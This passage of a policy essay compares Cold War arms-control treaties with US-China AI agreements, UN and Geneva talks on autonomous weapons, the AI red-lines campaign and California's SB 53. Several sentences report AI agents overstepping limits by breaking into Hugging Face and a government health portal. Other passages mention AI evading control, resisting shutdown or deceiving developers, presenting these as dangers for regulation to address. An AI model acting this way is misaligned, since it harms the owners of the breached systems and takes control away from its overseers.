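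Historians usually attribute the failure to ban testing to disputes over inspection and military opposition, rather than to a shortage of negotiating time. The Wilson Center's article presents Myrdal's package of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a test ban and a cut-off as a more balanced alternative, but does not claim that either superpower was ready to accept it. It also calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty "fairly successful" at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, although Myrdal had called it ineffective.

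The years after ENMOD also count against the displacement claim. The Geneva body completed no treaty between 1976 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992, so it had plenty of time for a test ban. It did not finish one until 1996, after the Cold War ended and the main nuclear powers had stopped testing or were about to. That treaty has still not entered into force.

The claim is more convincing about the earlier partial test ban of 1963. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests led to public protest in many countries. The treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, where they caused far less fallout, and much of the protest faded. The Joint Chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and President Kennedy agreed. By the time the superpowers began negotiating over the seabed, they faced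 much less public pressure to stop testing.

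## What limits on AI have the great powers agreed so far?

The United States, China and Russia have no binding treaty that sets "red lines", or absolute limits, on what AI systems may do or be used for. The United States and China have one written statement about nuclear weapons, a plan for a hotline, and a spoken understanding about military decisions that an American official described on television. Other governments have asked for much more, mainly through non-binding resolutions of the UN General Assembly.

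The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, has drawn up a binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States has signed it but China has not. The treaty sets general duties, such as assessing the risks an AI system poses to human rights, and it exempts national defence.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also called for care in developing military AI, but did not name anything that either country should stop doing.

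This is a political statement by the two presidents, not a treaty. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance, and either government could abandon it without notice.

The United States had already promised more than it did in the Lima statement. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it joined Britain and France in committing to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China joined the Lima statement, but that covered only the decision itself, and Russia was not party to either commitment.

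The difference could matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles, and recommends launching before they land. A president with six minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even if nobody had time to check the warning. The 2022 wording would also require people to be involved in producing the warning.

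### A hotline with two names

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI as part of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It was the first within the trade talks, but officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

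Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to start on protocols for major risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* from the Hong Kong finance site now財經. Neither government would cause either of these dangers on purpose.

President Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and on 25 September the Americans announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

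The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", for "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government evidently didn't feel bound to use the term in its own announcement. The disagreement is harmless in a promise to talk, because everyone knows what both names refer to, but it would be a problem in a treaty, where "super intelligence" could easily be read as covering only the most advanced systems.

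Neither announcement limits what either country may build or use. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcements did not give a starting date for the channel, define the incidents that would justify using it, or specify what information each side would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu suggested that an "incident" might mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash, and asked who would staff each end of the line.

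Incidents of the kind the channel is meant for had already happened. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar hit a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack. A phone call might help, but only if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them.

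In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists described what the two governments would have to settle first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each would need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

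The channel could prevent an accidental war, which would be a considerable achievement, but it places no limit on AI. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't restrict any weapons either.

### What came out of the November meeting

Both announcements promised another exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

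Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced their agreement on military AI, which he considered one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying first that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he stated it as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

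These are at least two different rules. If humans must be involved in every military decision, a drone could not choose its own target. If they must be involved only in launching a major operation, a general could approve an attack by 500 drones and let each one choose its own target. Bessent returned to the word "major", so he probably meant the narrower rule. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz, also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

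Even the narrower rule goes further than the Lima statement in one respect, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But there is much weaker evidence for it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so the evidence is Bessent's account.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report mentioned no limit on weapons, and Xi had used nearly the same phrase in September. He may have agreed in private to exactly what Bessent described, or he may have repeated his usual formula and Bessent interpreted it generously.

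Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained what the rule covered or how anyone would enforce it.

The presidents' meeting arguably fulfilled the promise of an exchange by November. Officials also planned a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for the 27th, again within the trade talks. It isn't clear whether that session took place, and no draft limit from it is publicly known.

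Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He pointed out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to avoid restricting themselves. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

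### What the General Assembly has asked for

Other governments wanted more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, introduced by Mexico, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. It called for human control and oversight of such systems. More than 110 governments voted for it. The United States and Russia were among the fewer than ten that voted against it.

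The American vote against the resolution seems inconsistent with the Lima statement a year earlier. One possible reason for the vote is that the resolution covered the whole system, including the networks that carry warnings and orders, while the Lima statement covered only the final decision. An American official could consistently support the statement and oppose the resolution. The vote is harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, whose wording also covered the information behind a decision, unless Washington objected to other governments setting the terms.

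The Assembly has voted more often on autonomous weapons. Once a person has switched them on, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

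The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, led by Austria, in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, a year later, received 166 votes and set up consultations in New York. A third, in December 2025, received 164 votes and called on governments to finish work on the elements of a possible agreement. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third.

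In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee approved a stronger text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument.

These votes show how many governments want rules, but the resolutions do not prohibit any weapons, and the Assembly cannot make the states that build autonomous weapons negotiate.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

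Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly pursued it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used on a battlefield. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but only if none of them objects.

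In a 2022 paper for the convention's expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allowing the rest under regulation. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and changes its own behaviour by learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, an engineer could avoid it by removing any one of them, for example by adding an off switch.

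The parties began their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. The experts had already reached consensus on what an instrument might contain, but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding one. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

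The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions earlier that week.

Governments agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

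Nakamitsu has a point, because the group now has a mandate to write an instrument, not just discuss what one might contain. But any party can block the result in 2028, and the group could recommend a non-binding text. Some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. A treaty made that way would not need American or Russian consent, but it would bind neither country unless it joined.

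The general law of war applies to autonomous weapons even without a new protocol, as it does to environmental warfare. The ICRC wants specific rules because it doubts that a commander can obey that law with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict. It asks governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

Bessent described the Trump–Xi understanding on American television the day before the Geneva conference ended. The narrower reading of it would permit most of what the ICRC wants to prohibit, as long as someone had approved the operation.

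### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The widest list of proposed limits came from outside government. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three organisations had prepared it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and researchers at AI companies.

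The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to create strong ways to enforce them. The organisers offered four examples about how people use AI and four about what the systems can do, but the signatories did not settle the list.

| Example of a red line | Have the great powers agreed anything close to it? |
|---|---|
| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | The United States and China have, in a political statement |
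| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | No, although talks continue in Geneva |
| No mass surveillance or social scoring | No binding limit |
| No AI that passes itself off as human | No |
| No uncontrolled release of AI agents able to attack vital infrastructure | No, although the planned US–China channel would cover such accidents |
| No AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Only indirectly |
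| No AI that copies or greatly improves itself without human permission | No |
| No AI that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of it | No |

The Biological Weapons Convention binds states whether or not they use AI, but it was not written to stop a company from releasing a model that would give users instructions for making a biological weapon.

On social scoring, the organisers could cite a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which is not a treaty. In it, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had agreed that governments should not use AI for social scoring.

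No great power has used the Call as the basis for negotiations. Two days after the announcement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. He was stating general policy, not answering the signatories, but that policy ruled out much of what they wanted.

A year later, in Shenzhen, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that "we have to watch it". Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His government has not followed up with a draft treaty that would stop China from building any specific kind of AI.

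### The texts side by side

None of the texts below is a binding treaty. The last column lists what a government could still do without going against the text, although other laws may forbid some of it.

| Text | Who drafted it | What it forbids | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | AI in warning systems and in advice to leaders; all conventional weapons |
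| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing | Everything |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | United States and China, with no published text | Launching a major military operation without human involvement | On the narrower reading, weapons that choose their own targets within an approved operation |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Mexico | Nothing in law; it calls for human control and oversight | AI in nuclear command under human oversight; AI in conventional forces |
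| Resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026 | Austria led the first | Nothing in law; the 2026 text calls for negotiations | All autonomous weapons, until governments agree on rules |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, by consensus | Nothing yet | All autonomous weapons, subject to the existing law of war |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Three non-governmental organisations | Nothing in law; its organisers suggest eight prohibitions | Uses of AI outside whatever red lines governments choose |

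## Would AI red lines drafted by great powers face the same charge?

Nobody can test the charge on an AI treaty yet, because the United States and China have not written one. But some red lines are more likely than others, and we can estimate what each power would give up by accepting them. The evidence is weaker than for the Cold War treaties, because outsiders have not read either government's internal memoranda, as they have Kissinger's, and have to infer motives from speeches, votes and a few very short texts.

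### Human control of nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons comes closest to prohibiting only what neither side wants. Biden and Xi rejected the idea in Lima, and a president has little to gain from handing such an important decision to a machine.

The gain isn't quite zero, though. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, usually called Perimeter, that could transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, duty officers still had to take part. A government that feared such an attack might want to automate the officers' role, so the ban could restrain Russia more than it would restrain the two countries that made the Lima statement.

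American or Chinese drafters would probably try to exempt the steps that come before the decision. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. His warning was about military command in general, but it applies equally to a president with six minutes to decide.

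AI warning systems are already lawful, since no treaty forbids them, but a treaty limited to the final decision might make them look safer than they are. A defence minister asked about a faulty warning system could truthfully reply that a human always decides.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The United States and China both seem to want some autonomous weapons, so a complete ban would require them to give up something they want. Since 2012 American policy has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows weapons that pick their own targets. China's 2022 proposal would have banned only weapons with five unusual features at once.

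The word "major" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding is already a threshold clause. Suppose a commander sends out ten drones a night for thirty nights and lets them choose their targets. Nobody would call ten drones a major operation, but 300 flights could do as much damage as one large raid. Rainmaking raised the same problem, because American officials apparently judged each operation separately. Unless an AI agreement counts repeated operations together, a commander could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

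Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He may have meant that both sides would keep the rule even if the competition intensified. But a rule that covers only major operations also leaves most of the competition unrestricted.

Of the likely red lines, this one fits the carve-out claim best. The permission claim is also more worrying here than it was for rainmaking, because armies would probably use the exempt weapons. An officer could call a swarm of drones a responsible system because a general had approved the mission.

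### Help with biological weapons

Neither government wants a chatbot to teach a terrorist how to make a pathogen. A joint ban on such help would mainly restrain companies and their customers, so the governments drafting it would give up very little. This is a weak objection to the ban, because most legislators who outlaw arson also give up very little. The ban would also be harder to escape than the Seabed Treaty. A country planning nuclear blackmail could decline to sign that treaty, but a company can't opt out of its own government's laws.

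The governments themselves are a harder case. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, but so did the Soviet Union while it ran Biopreparat. Drafters would surely exempt defensive research, because laboratories need to understand pathogens to design vaccines, but a government with a secret weapons programme would describe it as defensive.

Drafters might also want to protect companies that publish their models for anyone to download. After publication, a company can't take a model back or monitor how people use it. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the two powers still disagree about open-source models. They could settle for a ban on "expert-level" help, a phrase that California already uses in its AI law. Such a ban could still let a model give a novice a hundred small pieces of advice, each below expert level.

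### Systems that build their successors

A ban on AI systems that develop better AI systems without human direction would restrict something both powers have reason to want, because faster research could help either of them win. The economist García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither Washington nor Beijing "intends to slow down". If each expects to win, each will care more about keeping its own freedom to build these systems than about the danger of its rival having the same freedom. Myrdal suspected the same of the officers who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons.

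The words "without human direction" would give the drafters their exemption. A laboratory could have AI systems propose a new model, write its code and run the tests, with a manager approving the plan on Monday and the result on Friday. A human would be in charge, at least on paper, so a narrow ban would seem to allow all of this. To close this gap, the drafters would have to specify which steps a person must take and what the person must understand before approving them.

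Another approach is to limit the size of AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring for training runs above 10²² floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and prohibit those above 10²⁴.

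Nobody could call that treaty empty, since it would forbid the main work of the leading companies in both countries. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress, because companies could still improve their data and algorithms. This is presumably why MIRI wants to restrict research as well.

Even under MIRI's plan, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide on policies, budgets and challenge inspections by unanimous consent. That would give the two countries much more formal power than the United States and the Soviet Union had as co-chairmen in Geneva.

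### Would a small AI treaty crowd out a larger one?

In 1974 Kissinger told his colleagues that bilateral talks were a way to block discussion at the UN. No American or Chinese official is known to have said anything similar about AI. The Trump administration openly rejects international regulation, so it has less need for a small treaty as an excuse.

The displacement claim could become stronger if Washington and Beijing turned the Lima statement into a treaty just as many governments were pressing for limits on autonomous weapons. Delegates could then fairly ask whether the timing was deliberate, but they would still have to show that a treaty limiting those weapons was otherwise achievable.

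### What outsiders have said about rules made by two powers

Much of the criticism from outside the two powers has been about exclusion. Twenty-two political leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president posted on his website on 21 September. They asked for mandatory testing of companies' most advanced models before release and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene governments when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

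The first signatories included Canada and the Netherlands, which had pressed for better verification in the 1970s, but not Sweden, Mexico or India. The signatories did not criticize American or Chinese diplomacy or mention any Cold War treaty. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that their statement is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined. The statement asks no government to give up any particular activity, so a critic could call it emptier than the Seabed Treaty.

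An Indian commentary in The Tribune comes closer to the old charge. Its writer complained that the two powers had "built a private room for themselves" and urged India to help define AI incidents and capability thresholds before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions between themselves and hand them to everyone else. That is a good description of what happened in August 1975. But the writer's own comparison was with the 1963 hotline, which both sides could use because they understood what a nuclear incident was.

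The writer also thought that competition for markets between Washington and Beijing might limit collusion and give countries like India some leverage, an advantage the nonaligned governments did not have to the same degree.

*A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026), published in Indonesia's The Jakarta Post, criticized what the agreements leave out. It described the superpowers' consensus as "accelerate, audit and communicate, but do not constrain". Southeast Asian banks, ports and governments are likely to use American and Chinese systems that their own countries often can't evaluate, and the region has no seat in the talks. The article called for ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental organisation, to create its own safeguards.

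Gideon Rachman was gloomier about such efforts in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He thought smaller countries already depended dangerously on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse. In Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Abdel-Hameed Nawar argued that governments must help draft standards now or import rules later that ignore their priorities.

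Writers who do cite the Cold War often use other precedents. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, compares the Shenzhen summit with Yalta and détente. *The Great AI Race* (2026), by the Indian scholar Harsh Pant, likens AI to nuclear technology because both became central to strategic competition. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a defensive alliance between former rivals is a better model for an AI agreement than nuclear nonproliferation.

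The earlier *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the bans on weapons of mass destruction in space and on biological weapons among the successes of arms control, though it acknowledges that even the successes showed the limits of arms control. Calling the space ban a success is open to the objection that Downs and colleagues made about compliance records, and the ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

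Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, an Indian proposal from before the release of GPT-5, makes the clearest use of a Cold War treaty as a warning. It calls for an "inverse" Non-Proliferation Treaty. The original treaty gave privileges to five nuclear states, whereas the new agreement would restrain only a few very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese. It would cap computing power for ten years, with reviews every five.

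The proposed cap is 100,000 times what India's language models were then using. India would therefore give up only something it had no means of doing, so the charge made against the superpowers would apply here to a middle power. Restraining the leading companies could still be worthwhile, but the proposal shows that middle powers can also draft self-serving limits.

### Can middle powers make their own agreement?

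Some hoped that the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 would give middle powers a way to shape the rules. Anton Tamarovich, of HSE University in Moscow, wrote that the summit did not produce a unified system of governance.

Middle powers also belong to competing groups. The Standard reported that the American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories and that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members. Kazakhstan has joined both. Australia and Singapore have signed Pax Silica and kept up AI talks with Beijing.

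Japan and South Korea have bargaining power because Japan supplies materials and equipment for making chips and South Korea dominates the market for advanced memory. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can keep some choice over technology. MIRI goes further and claims that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud computing could enforce an agreement even if some countries did not adopt it.

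Sweden and Mexico had nothing comparable to withhold in 1976. Today, the companies that would lose sales are in countries such as Japan and South Korea, which both depend on the United States for their defence. A middle-power agreement would need these countries' cooperation most, but they would also be under the most pressure to refuse.

### A threshold in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, illustrates how a threshold clause might work in AI rules, though it is a state law about companies, not an agreement between governments. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's treaty would prohibit training.

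According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. As in ENMOD, "or" joins the tests, so meeting one is enough.

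Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to disable hospital computers in several cities and then leaves it to work alone. Fifty people die or suffer serious injuries, and property damage comes to $900 million. The attack stays just below both lines, although one more injured patient would put it over the casualty line. If the criminal repeats the attack a month later, the totals reach 100 people and $1.8 billion, but the company could argue that these were two incidents and that neither counts.

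An attack that falls below the line is still illegal, because hacking and killing are crimes. SB 53 is mainly about planning and disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and developers must report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. If the agent had escaped human control, even one injury would have required a report. In this example the agent did what its user wanted, so the company probably would not have to report either attack.

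The threshold was open to bargaining. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee put it at "more than 100" people, and a later Assembly analysis put it at "more than 50". This change made the law stricter, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law overall.

SB 53 also exempts risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". That looks like a carve-out for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, though California may simply have wanted to avoid a legal fight it would probably lose.

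Less than ten months after the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the law did not cover the breach (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

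OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, a request that Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called a surprising reversal. The company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would depend on what a model does, not on a certain number of injuries.

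Mexico warned in 1976 that ENMOD's threshold would become a precedent, and the threshold in California's SB 53 might become one too. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance around the world.

### Where the Cold War comparison breaks down

The superpowers controlled the weapons they discussed in Geneva, but private companies build the leading AI systems, so an American signature on a treaty would achieve little without domestic laws binding those companies. Companies can also lobby against a limit their government would accept. But they don't always want weaker rules, as OpenAI's request shows, and a company that already meets a standard may be happy to see its competitors bound by it.

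AI also has a large industry behind it already. According to García Herrero, the largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Nixon wanted to ban seabed weapons before an arms race could start, but it is too late to do that with AI. The technology has organised opponents too, whereas few voters in 1969 had an opinion about the seabed. García Herrero reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

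AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to tell whether a ban will restrict anyone when governments sign it. The Seabed Treaty took just over three years from the first Soviet draft to entry into force. Finke assumes that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. China could overtake the United States within three years, and a limit that seemed harmless to one of them when it was drafted might seriously constrain that country by the time it took effect.

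The most hopeful difference is that an AI accident could harm the country that built the system. In the model of two rivals, a ban changes a power's position by *L* − *G*, where *L* is its loss from the rival's freedom to act and *G* is its gain from its own. If its own systems would also cause it expected damage of *h*, the change is *L* − *G* + *h*. Power A refused to ban the activity especially useful to it because the ban would have left it 10 units worse off (50 − 60 = −10). If A also expected 15 units of damage from its own accidents, the ban would leave it 5 units better off, and A would sign.

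This works only if A's leaders believe the accidents could happen. Finke assumes that governments would have to take the danger of AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s before agreeing to a real limit. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If A and B protect themselves well against accidents, they may lose interest in accidents elsewhere, and countries that depend on foreign systems would be no better off.

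### Which drafting remedies have a good record?

The simplest remedy is to leave out the threshold. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and both superpowers accepted it. The Soviets cheated anyway, but without a threshold nobody could defend even a small weapons programme as lawful. A complete ban is harder to write for AI, because a treaty against all AI in nuclear command would presumably also forbid spam filters on the command's email. Drafters could instead list acts that always violate the treaty, as the Understanding on ENMOD's Article II was meant to do. Putting the list in the treaty itself would avoid a dispute over its legal status.

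A clause denying implied permission would be easy to add. It might read, "Nothing in this agreement makes lawful any use of AI that it does not prohibit." Article VIII of the Biological Weapons Convention is similar. It provides that the convention does not weaken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

That clause was useful because there was an older ban to preserve. Few binding international rules deal specifically with AI, so a similar clause would have little to preserve beyond the general law of war and human rights law. In ENMOD, such a clause would have answered García Robles's claim that the treaty created a right to make rain, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from making rain.

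Review dates have a mixed record. The Seabed Treaty's first review came on time but changed nothing. ENMOD's parties stopped meeting after 1992, partly because they would hold another conference only if enough governments asked for one. An AI treaty would need fixed review dates, and its parties would have to review the threshold itself. California requires an annual review of several definitions in SB 53, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

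What happens if the parties can't agree also matters. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them, and warns that companies might spend that period preparing to expand. ENMOD's critics wanted reviews to make the rules stricter. Drafters could pursue that aim by keeping the ban permanent and giving the exemption an expiry date. The freedom to use autonomous weapons in smaller operations would end after, say, three years unless every party agreed to renew it, so a power that wanted the exemption would have to argue for it in public.

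A promise to keep negotiating has worked at least once. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1993. That treaty took more than twenty years and probably owed more to the end of the Cold War than to Article IX. Still, Article IX named a particular class of weapons, whereas Article V of the Seabed Treaty referred only to preventing an arms race. Romania's suggestion in 1976 was stronger than either, since governments would have promised not to use the exempt techniques while they negotiated. An AI agreement could include the same promise for autonomous weapons below the "major" line.

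Other governments would help most if they joined the drafting before the great powers had finished bargaining. Outside governments improved both the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD despite joining late, but they had less success with anything the superpowers' armed forces wanted to keep.

Wide participation doesn't guarantee a strong text. According to Arab News, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, but it was not a treaty and bound none of them. Outside governments would probably gain more from a few seats in a negotiation about a real prohibition, especially if those seats went to countries that supply AI chips.
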